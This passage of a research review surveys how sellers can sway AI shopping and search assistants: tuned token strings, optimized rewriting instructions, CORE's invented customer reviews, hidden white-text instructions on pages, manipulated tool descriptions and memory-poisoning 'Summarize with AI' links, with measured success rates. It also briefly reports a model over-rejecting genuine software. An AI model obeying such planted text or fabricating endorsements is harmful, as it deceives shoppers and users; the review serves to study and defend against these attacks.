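RAF improved the average rank on all four models, while STS did worse than 5.5 on every one. This doesn't prove that the STS strings did harm, because Xing and colleagues assumed the 5.5 baseline and did not report ranks for unedited listings. A better baseline is a version of RAF with the ranking loss switched off, which only added fluent text. It averaged 5.81 on Llama-3.1-8B, so length alone did not help, and STS did no better. Xing and colleagues do not state whether they shuffled the listings while tuning the STS strings, the step that had made the method work in 2024.

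Requiring the text to be readable made it more effective. When the researchers switched off the readability loss, the average rank on Llama-3.1-8B worsened from 3.69 to 5.01. They think the search had trouble converging because the shortlist changed too much from one step to the next without that constraint.

Neither loss depends on whether the text is true. In one example, RAF generated text saying that an imaginary novel called *The Lost Expedition* had won the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction, and the book ranked first. The method also tended to add the same phrases to different products, such as "stainless steel body" for both an espresso machine and a cappuccino maker, whether or not the listing supported them.

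Text that a seller tunes on a free model may not work on a commercial one. For cameras, additions tuned on Llama-3.1-8B gave an average rank of 3.37 on that model and between 3.32 and 3.92 on the other three open models, but 5.76 on GPT-5.1, which is no better than chance. Xing and colleagues say they do not claim to have a reliable method for closed models.

### Searching for a better rewriting instruction

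A seller can also let a language model choose the words and search for the best instruction to give it. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *E-GEO*, using 7,151 requests from a Reddit forum about durable products. The requests are longer than ordinary search queries. One person wanted an alarm clock with a separate alarm for each day of the week, and had already rejected one clock as poorly built. For each request, the researchers took the ten closest matches from a collection of 48 million Amazon products.

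GPT-4o ranked the ten products. The researchers then picked one of them, had GPT-4o rewrite its description and ranked the list again. The rewriter saw the description but not the shopper's request, so a rewriting instruction had to work for requests that weren't known in advance. An STS, by contrast, is created for a known request.

The researchers began with 15 common pieces of advice. Ten of them had almost no effect or lowered the product's rank. The table shows the average number of places the product moved for nine of the 15, with positive numbers for places gained.

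| Instruction to the rewriter | Change in rank |
|---|---|
| Highlight advantages over competitors | +0.71 |
| Emphasize quality | +0.65 |
| Format like a model's own output | +0.28 |
| Add a list of questions and answers | +0.06 |
| Improve the flow | +0.02 |
| Use headings and bullet points | −0.35 |
| Use technical terms | −0.49 |
| Cut to one sentence | −1.66 |
| Turn into a short story | −4.03 |

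Improving the flow of web pages and adding technical terms to them both helped in the 2023 experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues. Here, improving the flow did not improve a product's rank, and adding technical terms lowered it. The two experiments used different models and measures, but a seller should not assume that text an assistant quotes more will also make it rank the product higher.

The short story was meant to fail, with the facts about the product left out on instruction. A product picked at random from ten starts at an average rank of 5.5, so it can gain or lose at most 4.5 places on average. A loss of 4.03 places means GPT-4o put most of the stories at or near the bottom of the list.

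To improve the instructions, the researchers used another copy of GPT-4o as an optimizer. In each round, it took the current instruction, its score on a batch of 100 requests and the record of earlier attempts, and wrote a revised instruction. After ten rounds, they kept the version that had scored best on 1,000 separate requests and tested it on the remaining 5,151. All 15 optimized instructions raised the average rank, by between 0.68 and 1.61 places. Even the storytelling instruction ended up raising it by 1.22 places.

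These gains are comparable in size to those from token-by-token search. RAF's average rank across all the results in the earlier table is about 3.65, roughly 1.85 places better than chance, but it needed access to a model's parameters. The best instruction in E-GEO gained 1.61 places on GPT-4o using only ordinary requests to the model. The comparison is rough because the products and ranking models were different.

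The optimized instructions also grew more alike, although their starting points had little in common. Twelve of the 15 told the rewriter to keep the facts unchanged. Later, three volunteers compared 100 rewritten descriptions with the originals and rated the rewrites' accuracy at 91.1 out of 100 on average, with no score below 77. This check covered the rewrites from only one instruction.

In a revised version of the study, Bagga and colleagues enlarged the set to 13,746 requests and had five other models do the ranking. Eleven of the 15 pieces of advice now did worse than a simple one-sentence instruction. Optimization improved the score in 63 of the 75 combinations of instruction and model, but much of the improvement came from repairing bad instructions. The storytelling instruction rose about four places on every model because it had started lowest.

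With GPT-5 as the ranking model, the optimized instructions scored between −0.50 and +0.11 places, and 11 of the 15 scored below zero. With Llama, the best reached +0.67. The GPT-5 results fit those for RAF, which gained nothing on GPT-5.1. Newer and larger models may be harder to sway, or the methods may have failed to transfer, since neither team had tuned its text on the GPT-5 model it tested. Scores for Claude, which the researchers also kept out of the tuning, ranged from −0.64 to +0.40.

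In the revised study, Bagga and colleagues also told the ranking models to demote manipulative descriptions, then optimized an instruction that at first demanded extreme superlatives and guarantees. The instruction gradually changed to ask for careful, factual-sounding prose, and its effect on GPT-5 went from a loss of 4.14 places to a gain of 0.52. They conclude that ranking models reward better content. The change in tone fits that conclusion, but a restrained sentence can still be false, and the ranking models had no independent way of checking claims.

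### CORE: arguments and reviews added to a listing

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects on commercial models. Its method, CORE, adds one of three kinds of text to a listing.

The simplest is a short string of tokens, much like an STS. The researchers can't access the parameters of commercial models, so they tune the string on Llama-3.1-8B, after showing that model a few sample answers to imitate.

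Another is a piece of reasoning that compares the product with its rivals, step by step, and concludes that it is the best choice. The last is a customer review that makes a similar comparison in the past tense, as the experience of somebody who owns the product. CORE develops the reasoning and the reviews through a loop of ordinary requests:

1. A language model reads the shopper's question and all ten listings, and drafts a text in favour of the target.
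2. CORE adds the draft to the target's listing and asks the assistant's model to rank the products.
3. A language model compares the new ranking with the one the seller wants, and revises the draft if they differ too much.
4. The loop ends when the two rankings are similar enough or the allowed number of attempts runs out.

On average, a piece of reasoning took 3.1 to 4.6 rounds and cost one to six cents, so a small seller could easily afford one for every product in its catalogue.

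To test the method, the researchers built ProductBench, which covers 15 categories of Amazon products with 200 products in each. For every product, they collected the first ten results from Amazon's search, then tried to promote the last of the ten. The ranking models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

Without added text, the last product never reached the top five. With the best kind of text for each case, it came first in 80.3% of trials on average, reached the top three in 86.6% and the top five in 91.4%. Jin and colleagues also ran STS and RAF on home and kitchen products. The table shows how often each method took the last product to first place.

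| Added text | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 32.5% | 31.5% | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| CORE, string | 33.0% | 31.0% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| RAF | 44.0% | 46.0% | 48.5% | 41.0% |
| CORE, reasoning | 81.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| CORE, review | 79.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 78.5% |

The comparison favours CORE's reasoning and reviews, because the loop tuned them on the same model that later ranked the products, while the other texts came from Llama-3.1-8B and had to transfer to the ranking models. Transfer explains only part of the gap, because reviews tuned on GPT-4o and used unchanged on the other three models still put the product first in 58% to 68% of trials. Reasoning and reviews also worked outside shopping, with success rates of 68.5% to 81% when added to reference passages and travel itineraries.

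STS and RAF do noticeably better here than in the tests by Xing and colleagues, where STS was no better than chance on any model and RAF failed on GPT-5.1. One possible reason is that ProductBench always puts the target last, while Xing and colleagues shuffled their lists. Kumar and Lakkaraju had found that a string can work well with the products in one order and poorly in others. Another possible reason is that the commercial models in Jin and colleagues' test are older than GPT-5.1.

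### The order of the listings

The starting figure of 0% needs explaining, because it makes the 80.3% look so dramatic. If a model ranked ten products at random, the last one would come first in 10% of trials and reach the top five in half of them. Jin and colleagues attribute the zero to position bias, meaning that the model favours listings near the start of its context. They describe it with this equation:

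ln Pr(product at position *k* comes first) = *f* − λ*k* + *c*

In the equation, *f* measures how well the text suits the shopper's question, λ is the penalty for each step down the list, and *c* is a constant. Jin and colleagues use a λ of 0.3 as an example. At that value, the product listed first is e^(0.3 × 9), or about 15, times as likely to win as an equally suitable product listed tenth. Text added to the tenth product's listing can make up the difference by raising its *f* by 2.7.

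However, the example does not explain a rate of zero. If the ten products are equally suitable and their chances of coming first add up to 1, the last one should come first 1.8% of the time. Over the 3,000 products in ProductBench, that would happen about 55 times for each model, but the researchers report no cases. The models must have kept almost exactly to Amazon's order. Yet in E-GEO, GPT-4o moved products by several places when their descriptions were rewritten as short stories. Models that normally copy the order they receive are an unusual test of persuasion, and results may differ for an assistant that ranks products itself.

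Jin and colleagues also made the three kinds of text compete. They took the top three products for each question, gave one text to each and tried all six possible orders. These are the results for GPT-4o, with the share of trials in which the product with each text came first:

| Order in the context | String | Reasoning | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| String, reasoning, review | 4.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% |
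| String, review, reasoning | 2.5% | 31.5% | 66.0% |
| Reasoning, string, review | 5.5% | 68.0% | 26.5% |
| Reasoning, review, string | 6.0% | 64.0% | 30.0% |
| Review, string, reasoning | 7.5% | 19.0% | 73.5% |
| Review, reasoning, string | 5.5% | 19.5% | 75.0% |

In five of the six orders, the earlier of the two readable texts won most often. In the other order, shown in the top row, the review won most often despite coming last. The string never won most often, even when it came first. Averaged over all six orders, the review won 54.8% of the time, the reasoning 40.0% and the string 5.2%. A seller who buys or earns a better position in the search results therefore keeps an advantage after everyone has added persuasive text, but a good text can sometimes overcome that advantage.

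### Known questions and invented buyers

CORE also uses information that most sellers lack. It tunes each text to one question and one list of nine rivals, then measures success on that same question and list. A dehumidifier manufacturer doesn't know how the next shopper will phrase a request or which machines the assistant will retrieve. E-GEO is closer to the manufacturer's position because its rewriter isn't given the request, and its gains are much smaller.

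The researchers describe their four models as having search capabilities, but the models did not search for the products in the test. The researchers gave them ten listings and told them to use nothing else, so this was a fixed-context test, like the other three experiments. Martinez found no technique in the literature up to July 2026 that had a stable effect, across platforms and over time, on whether an assistant finds a page or on what the assistant's users do afterwards.

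The effect of length is also unresolved. CORE's published examples of reasoning and reviews are several paragraphs long, while its strings are very short. CORE reports no test with neutral text as long as the reasoning or the reviews. Extra length without persuasion had no effect in the RAF experiment, but that experiment used only 30 tokens and a small model.

A more serious problem is that the reviews are fabricated. The model is instructed to write "as if you had purchased and compared the product with alternatives". In a published example about an air fryer, an invented reviewer recalls six months of testing, a picky teenager who approved of the chicken wings, and several disappointing rivals. Twenty human readers suspected manipulation in 18.4% of these reviews, compared with 12.0% of untouched listings, so shoppers would have trouble spotting them too. ProductBench does not measure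 how well honest reviews would work, because the success rate does not depend on whether anybody bought the product.

The same laboratory has a commercial interest in the method. Its project page at the University of Illinois describes TopCited.AI as a GEO platform that grew out of the laboratory's work and applies CORE. This doesn't discredit the results, but they should be replicated by people who don't sell the service. The laboratory is more cautious in its University of Illinois guide for sellers, *How to Test Whether Your Product Descriptions Influence AI Shopping Recommendations*. The guide tells them to keep their additions truthful and to treat the 80.3% as an upper reference point from a controlled study that doesn't guarantee the same result for any single product. It also recommends changing one thing at a time, repeating each test, and comparing the results with the unedited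 listing's.

### When the assistant makes the purchase

Ranking first may matter more when the assistant buys the product itself. A person shown three recommendations may choose the second, but an agent told to buy one dehumidifier may take its first choice. The average gain in rank is then a poor guide to sales. An edit that moved every product from sixth to fifth would gain one place on average but bring no extra sales from such an agent. The average gain would be the same if the edit moved one product in nine from tenth to first and left the others where they were, but it would then win about 11% of the purchases.

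E-GEO's averages cannot separate these two cases. CORE counts first places, so its measure is more relevant to an agent of this kind, but its models only wrote rankings and never placed an order. An agent that spends a customer's money might also have a budget. Llama-2 had no exact limit when it recommended a $199 coffee machine to someone who wanted an affordable one, and it would have been easier to check the price against a firm maximum of $100.

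## Instructions hidden in pages and links to sway an assistant

A seller can also use prompt injection, telling the model what to recommend instead of describing the product. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) introduced a broader term, "preference manipulation attack", for third-party text crafted to make a model favour one option over its rivals, with or without instructions. They tested such text on two assistants then in public use, Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

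### Fictitious cameras on Bing

Researchers from ETH Zurich put 50 dummy pages on their own domain, spylab.ai. The pages covered cameras, books and news stories that didn't exist, so the model's training could not have biased it for or against them. Some pages contained instructions for the assistant in tiny white text that people would not notice. The instructions were to mention only that page's product and not to reveal the hidden text.

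The dummy pages ranked too low for Bing to find them from an ordinary question, so the researchers named the domain in their requests, asking Bing to look there for a list of cameras and recommend one. This also kept the fake products out of other people's search results. But real shoppers don't phrase requests this way, and the pages did not have to compete to be found, so the test measured the hidden text's effect once Bing was directed to the pages, not its total effect in ordinary searches.

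Bing usually summarized every camera, with a citation for each, before recommending any, so counting citations would not have shown which ones it recommended. For most camera tests, a program searched the answer for phrases such as "I recommend" followed by a product's name, and counted citations only if it found none. Bing could recommend several cameras in one answer, so the rates don't add up to 100%.

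In the simplest test, Bing compared two similar fictitious cameras. Without hidden text, it recommended both every time. With hidden text on one camera's page, it recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. The gap arose entirely because Bing recommended the other camera less often. If it still recommended the camera with hidden text every time, it recommended the other about 40% of the time.

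The researchers then made their cameras compete with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time, fictitious cameras with ordinary pages 34.0% of the time, and a fictitious camera with hidden text on its page 59.4% of the time. A sentence or two of invisible text therefore made up for the lack of a known brand. The paper's appendix suggests that both rates for fictitious cameras come from the same set of answers. If so, the hidden text may have lowered the rate for the other fictitious cameras, as it did in the two-camera test, and their rate might have been above 34.0% without the attack.

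In another test, the researchers left the domain out of their questions. They added a footnote to their laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. They then asked Perplexity about the laboratory ten times with each of three models. Perplexity read the page in 23 of the 30 runs and repeated the claim in all 23. Claude 3 Opus cited the laboratory's real website in five answers and warned in four of them that the site could not be trusted. Bing endorsed the GitHub page in all five of its runs. Hidden text can therefore work in an ordinary search, but the GitHub page already ranked near the top for that question, and a new page about dehumidifiers would not rank that high in its own searches.

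Nestaas and colleagues reported their findings to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building more protection. In April, Bing began reading the dummy pages in a different format, and the researchers' code no longer produced the same results. The percentages therefore come from an early version of the product.

### An attack from a third page

An assistant reads several pages together, so text on one page can change how it treats the others. To test this, Nestaas and colleagues invented several news outlets and tried to promote one, the Nachmittag Post. They put the hidden text on a different page and counted a trial as successful when Bing cited news only from the Post.

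The attack worked in at most 25% of trials, compared with 95% to 100% when the hidden text was on the promoted product's own page. It worked best from the last page that Bing read, the position a seller would least want in ordinary search results. It succeeded more often on Perplexity, where the last position was never the worst.

The low rate on Bing may have more to do with the difficulty of getting an assistant to ignore every other outlet than with the route. When the researchers used a third page to suppress a single news story instead, they succeeded about as often as with the cameras.

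In 80% of the successful attacks for the Post, Bing did not mention the page that contained the hidden text. A dehumidifier manufacturer could therefore place such text on a site with no visible connection to the company and plausibly deny involvement. The site would not need to rank very high either. When the researchers asked Bing Copilot about popular topics of 2023, half of its searches included at least one page that ranked below tenth in Bing's ordinary results.

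### Tuning the hidden message

Nestaas and colleagues wrote their hidden messages largely by trial and error. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*. They collected manufacturers' pages for 50 types of product, with eight brands of each, and tried to promote whichever product a model ranked lowest. A second language model proposed several messages, tested each one twice on the ranking model, kept the best, and wrote variations of those.

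Direct commands on their pages raised the lowest-ranked products by an average of 3.4 places with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 5.0 with GPT-4 Turbo and 6.0 with Llama 3 70B. The more capable GPT model was easier to manipulate, which is surprising because GPT-4 Turbo normally ranked products largely by name and paid little attention to the content of their pages. A seller could hardly have changed its ranking by improving an honest description.

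To test a commercial search system, Pfrommer and colleagues put altered pages online and gave their addresses to Sonar Large Online, a Perplexity model available to developers. They reused the messages tuned on GPT-4 Turbo, repeating each one 15 times through the page in case Sonar read only parts of it. The products rose by 2.89 places on average, or 54% of the distance to the top, compared with 83% on GPT-4 Turbo. As in the camera tests, the assistant did not have to find the pages itself.

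### Descriptions that win a choice between tools

Assistants also choose between tools, such as services that look up the weather or search the news. Each tool's provider writes a short description, and the model reads these descriptions to decide which tool to call. A provider that charges per call or earns advertising revenue gains each time the model picks its tool.

Nestaas and colleagues tested manipulated descriptions of plugins (add-on tools) on GPT-4 and Claude 3. Such a description made a plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as a comparable rival. In some cases, the plugin's selection rate rose from zero to more than 90%. Most users would never find out, because assistants often don't show why they picked a tool.

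Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, ran a similar test on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. For each of eight kinds of service, five models chose among six tools that did the same job. Random picks would have selected each tool 16.7% of the time. When one tool's description began with a sentence of extreme praise, the models chose that tool nearly 100% of the time.

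Because a reviewer might notice such a boast, the researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions in four subtler advertising styles and revise them repeatedly to look less suspicious. On average across the four styles, GPT-4o chose these descriptions 22% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 92%. The most effective style imitated an expert's endorsement, and every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 95% of the time. When five language models checked the descriptions for manipulation, they flagged 37.5% of the plain boasts and 10% of the original, honest descriptions, but none of the fake endorsements.

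The 16.7% baseline is an assumption, since Wang and colleagues did not measure how often each tool was chosen before they changed it. They used only ten requests per service, and many of the results are exactly 0% or 100%. A model that always picks the same tool can produce such results for reasons unrelated to the wording, such as the order of the list.

By contrast, plain praise gave no advantage in the plugin tests by Nestaas and colleagues. Their plugins offered news from different organizations, such as the BBC and CNN, so the model had other reasons to prefer one. The six tools in the later study had the same name and nearly the same description, so a boast was the main way to distinguish one from the others. Praise probably matters most for products with close substitutes, such as many dehumidifiers.

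### Persuasion without instructions

Developers can train a model to ignore commands in web pages, but this will not stop a seller whose text works without them. Nestaas and colleagues argued that some of their text worked without commands. Explicit instructions worked best on Bing, but in some cases greeting the assistant by name and praising the product was enough. For plugins, the researchers made wildly exaggerated claims, including accusations that all the rival providers were involved in serious crimes.

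Their published examples don't separate the two cleanly. The greeting to Bing also includes a request to hide the message from the user, and the accusations end with advice about which plugin to use. In another finding, hidden text worked better when it echoed the user's request. When both the request and the text mentioned the best camera to buy, the promoted camera was the only one in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 9% or less for other wordings. But the camera messages also contain instructions, so the echo may have made an instruction more effective. The boast in the study by Wang and colleagues is clearer evidence because it contains only a claim.

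In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) directly separated instructions from claims, using much newer models. They gave 13 models 44 requests for advice about health, finance, law and consumer technology. For each request, they took ten real Google results and replaced one to three of them with planted results that promoted a chosen brand. They counted a success when the final answer recommended that brand.

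In two of the tests, the visible page was harmless and the planted text was in hidden parts of its code. These two tests differed only in whether that text gave the model an instruction or stated a false claim as fact. The other tests used misleading search previews, one page from a fake authority, three seemingly independent sources that agreed, or a fake authority's page and two others that cited it. The table shows success rates for all 13 models and for three of them.

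| Planted material | Average of 13 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden false claim | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Misleading preview | 1.2% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fake authority | 14.2% | 27.3% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Three sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| Fake authority cited by two pages | 37.2% | 65.9% | 29.5% | 2.3% |

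Hidden instructions, which had worked almost every time on Bing in 2024, succeeded in only 2 of 572 trials by Chen and colleagues. Some of that drop is due to the different set-up, since Chen and colleagues did not keep revising their text until it worked, and they asked about more serious matters than cameras. But the same models often accepted false evidence. Adding sources raised the success rate if they appeared to be different, but repeating one source did not help. Filtering all commands out of the pages would therefore have stopped almost none of the successful attacks.

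Models also differed far more than the averages suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted brand, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of trials. But in a smaller test of skills (packages of instructions that users can install to extend an agent), GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated ones in 17 of 18 cases when several fake sources supported them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the other direction, rejecting a genuine piece of agent software in 8 of 10 cases even with no planted material. An assistant that avoids false recommendations this way is of little use to shoppers, because it also distrusts honest sellers.

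A seller does better with repeated attempts. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to edit a single web page to promote a real business, and a second to check how high the target model then ranked it. The editing model had up to 20 attempts with each technique. The target models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Apart from the edits, they always received the same pages in the same order.

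The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. Answers vary from run to run, so some of those successes could have been luck. The researchers tried the winning edits again in fresh sessions, where the edits put the business first 80.5% of the time on average. A seller who develops an edit this way and then publishes it would thus have about a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.805) of placing first in a new session, provided that the assistant retrieves the page along with the same competing pages.

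Plain statements that the business ranked first, and ready-made lists with it at the top, generally worked better than instructions, though how much better depended on the model. A seller who follows this evidence will write something that looks like an ordinary, if biased, review, with no hidden text and little for a security filter to detect.

### Hidden instructions on the open web

Some site owners use hidden instructions. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. They added results from two search services for internet-connected machines and reviewed the matches by hand. They confirmed about 15,400 injections, 87% of them invisible to people viewing the page.

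Only about a tenth of these, 1,521 on 139 sites, were meant to improve somebody's reputation. Many of the others were meant to disrupt automated readers or keep them from copying the content. The largest group of reputation messages, 1,040 from just 35 sites, promoted content or products, while 542 from two sites instructed the model to cite a particular source. (Some messages had more than one aim.) The search could find only familiar wording and didn't cover persuasive text without commands, so it greatly understates how much text on the web is meant to influence a model.

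The researchers also tested whether the instructions worked. They chose 100 at random, covering all purposes, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. Small models followed the hidden instruction in 4.2% of runs and commercial closed models in 0.6%. Across all the models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for the page's code, probably because the code shows that a sentence is hidden from human readers. In six cases, a model warned the user about the instruction and then obeyed it.

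Summarizing a page differs from choosing between products, so these rates don't measure how often a promotional message would change a recommendation. But like the results of Chen and colleagues, they suggest that crude commands now rarely work on leading models.

Google scanned the same public web archive and also found businesses using hidden text to make assistants promote them over their competitors. One elaborate example seemed to come from automated SEO software, which suggests that some sellers may be using injections they didn't write, or perhaps don't know about. Google did not publish a count of promotional injections. It reported a 32% rise between November 2025 and February 2026, but only for malicious injections, such as attempts to steal data or delete files.

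### "Summarize with AI" links

Text on a page can influence an answer only if the assistant reads the page. In February 2026, Microsoft described a technique that avoids this limit by using the assistant's memory, the store of facts and preferences that it keeps from one conversation to the next. It works in four steps:

1. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant, with a request already written into the web address.
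2. The visitor clicks, and the assistant runs the request. It asks for a summary of the page, and also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
3. The assistant may save this as though it were the user's own preference.
4. In a later conversation, the assistant adds the saved preference to its context, where it can influence the answer.

A shopper might click such a button on a manufacturer's article about damp basements, then several weeks later ask the assistant to recommend a dehumidifier. The button could influence the recommendation even if the manufacturer's page did not appear in the search results or the assistant did not search at all.

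The request also reaches the model as a message from the user, so training the model to distrust commands in web pages does not help much. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a study of how outside content can bias an assistant's memory, points out that systems supply saved memories to the model as trusted context. One false entry can therefore affect every request that recalls it. The study also describes an earlier attack, DrunkAgent, that used a product listing instead of a link. Instructions in the listing made a recommendation system save a promotional phrase, which then kept promoting the item.

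Microsoft's researchers found the links by reviewing 60 days of AI-related web addresses in email traffic. They identified more than 50 different requests from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. In most of the published examples, the company asked to be treated as a trusted or authoritative source, which is less direct than asking the assistant to recommend a product. In the most aggressive ones, companies tried to make the assistant save whole passages of advertising, with product features and selling points.

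Companies don't need technical skill to do this. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including ready-made code for adding the buttons to a website. The makers of these tools advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the request, or whether any later recommendation changed. It demonstrated the first three steps with an invented productivity website. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes screenshots of the demonstration, in which the assistant saved the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. The full request was visible in the input box while the assistant answered, so an attentive user could have noticed it.

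Microsoft says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. It has added protections to its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's sample came from email, so it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is on the web. *AI Recommendation Poisoning*, a later report by the security company Reflectiz, found similar buttons on the marketing and product-comparison pages of live websites, although most such links were harmless and did not ask the assistant to remember anything.

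## Do the gains survive realistic tests?

In most experiments so far, researchers edited one page and made sure the model would read it. That leaves open whether the same edits work on other kinds of question, whether a search system still finds the edited page, and whether more people visit it. Later studies examined all three questions and found smaller gains and sometimes losses.

### C-SEO Bench: six kinds of content

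*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the 2023 rewrites on two tasks. In one, a model recommends Amazon goods, video games or books from a set of descriptions. In the other, it answers questions from web pages, news articles or snippets of debates. The six collections contain 1,921 queries and 16,360 documents.

GPT-4o-mini rewrote the documents and also wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the same queries in a separate run. The researchers measured how many places earlier the answer cited a document after the edit. They added two methods of their own. "Content improvement" applies the older edits all at once, while "LLM guidance" leaves the text alone and puts a short structured summary above it. These are average gains for GPT-4o-mini, in places:

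| Change | Amazon goods | Games | Books | Web | News | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations added | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Statistics added | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.53 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| More fluent | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Content improvement | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| LLM guidance | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
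| Unedited, moved to the top of the context | 2.77 | 1.89 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.54 |

After correcting for the number of tests, only three gains from rewriting were statistically significant: LLM guidance for Amazon goods and for games, and content improvement for Amazon goods. The paper reports these as three of 54 combinations of nine methods and six domains, although its table lists ten methods. No method significantly helped with question answering. None worked on Haiku, where all ten lowered the average rank of Amazon goods.

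The average changes were small, but some products moved more. LLM guidance, the best method in the test, moved 26.2% of Amazon products up and 12.8% down, and left 61.0% where they were.

Moving an unedited document to the top of the context helped far more than any rewrite, in every domain and on both models. Most of that benefit comes from the top few positions. For Amazon goods, the averages imply that moving from second to first gains about 1.0 place in the answer, and moving from sixth to fourth gains about 0.5. Moving from tenth to seventh gains only 0.1, less than LLM guidance did. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO remains essential. But they moved the documents by hand, so they measured the effect of a better position without testing how a seller could get one.

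### Why this doesn't contradict the 2023 result

Aggarwal and colleagues measured a page's share of the answer, while Puerto and colleagues' C-SEO Bench measures the order of the citations. Suppose an answer about dehumidifiers has a 20-word sentence citing a review site, then a 10-word sentence citing the manufacturer's page. After the manufacturer edits its page, the new answer has a 15-word sentence citing the review site, then sentences of 15 and 10 words citing the manufacturer. The manufacturer's rescaled PAWC rises from 23% to 51%, but C-SEO Bench would record no gain because the page is still the second source cited.

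Puerto and colleagues also attribute the difference to the choice of measure, but they add that position-adjusted scores (PAWC) generally fell in the 2023 paper. The published results don't support that, since eight of the nine rewrites raised PAWC.

The measure may not explain the whole gap. Adding statistics helped especially with debates in 2023, yet here it lowered a document by 0.80 places on debate questions. The models were also newer, and in half of the domains the answer was a list of products with a brief justification for each, which leaves less room for one page to take a larger share. Applying both measures to the same answers would show how much of the gap comes from the measure.

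Like the 2023 test, C-SEO Bench compared edited pages with unedited ones. It also compared editing a page with moving it to a better position in the context, and even the significant gains from editing looked small by comparison. Both tests used a fixed context.

### SAGEO Arena: putting the search back

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built a complete search system around the model. It answers a query in three steps:

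1. A retriever compares the query with passages from 171,003 web documents and keeps the best 100.
2. A reranker reads the query together with each of those passages and reorders them.
3. GPT-5-mini reads the top ten and writes an answer with citations.

The researchers ran 2,700 queries from nine domains, including finance, biomedicine and shopping. For each query, they picked one page that had reached the model and had GPT-5-mini rewrite it without seeing the query. The rewrites used ten methods, including eight of the 2023 edits and AutoGEO's rules. The researchers then put the rewritten page back into the collection and ran the query again.

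| Part edited | In retriever's top 20 | In top 10 after reranking | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text, average of ten methods | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Body text, AutoGEO | 37% | 58% | 39% |
| Title and other structural fields, average | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both, average | 67% | 75% | 48% |

Relative to the starting rates, rewriting the body text reduced top-20 retrieval by about 9%, top-ten presence after reranking by 16% and citation by 6%. (A page outside the retriever's top 20 can still reach the model because the reranker receives 100 passages.)

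The loss at retrieval came mostly from changes in vocabulary. The retriever uses BM25, a standard method that scores a passage by how often it contains the query's words. Rare words count for more, and a longer text scores lower for the same number of matches. In one example, a rewriter replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines", a phrase people don't search for. AutoGEO lost the most because it greatly expanded the pages, which diluted the words people search for.

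The reranker gave lower scores to rewrites that strayed from the question or moved the answer to a later paragraph. Even a small drop in rank could exclude a page, since GPT-5-mini received only the top ten, and 5.8% of the chosen pages slipped from tenth place to eleventh.

The edits may still have helped the pages that reached GPT-5-mini. After the body edits, 84% of pages stayed in the top ten and GPT-5-mini cited 47% of all the chosen pages, or about 56% of those it received, up from 50%. For AutoGEO, the figure is 67%. Some of the increase is probably selection, since the pages that stay in the top ten are likely to be the most relevant, and the model might have cited them anyway. But the increase fits Martinez's explanation of the conflicting studies, in which an edit has a positive direct effect and a negative total effect.

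The size of the losses depends on the set-up. Every chosen page started in the top ten, so edits could only lower its presence there, and the main results include no meaningless edit as a control to show how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The retriever matters even more. When Kim and colleagues replaced BM25 with a retriever that compares meanings instead of words, the average loss at retrieval shrank from 9% to 2%, and AutoGEO's from 36% to 2%. Combining the two retrievers gave an average loss of 5%. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, the edits reduced citations by 12%, twice the loss with GPT-5-mini.

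Editing the structural fields (the title, description, headings and machine-readable labels) improved retrieval by 22%. The design of the system favours such edits. It ranks every field of a page separately and adds up the results:

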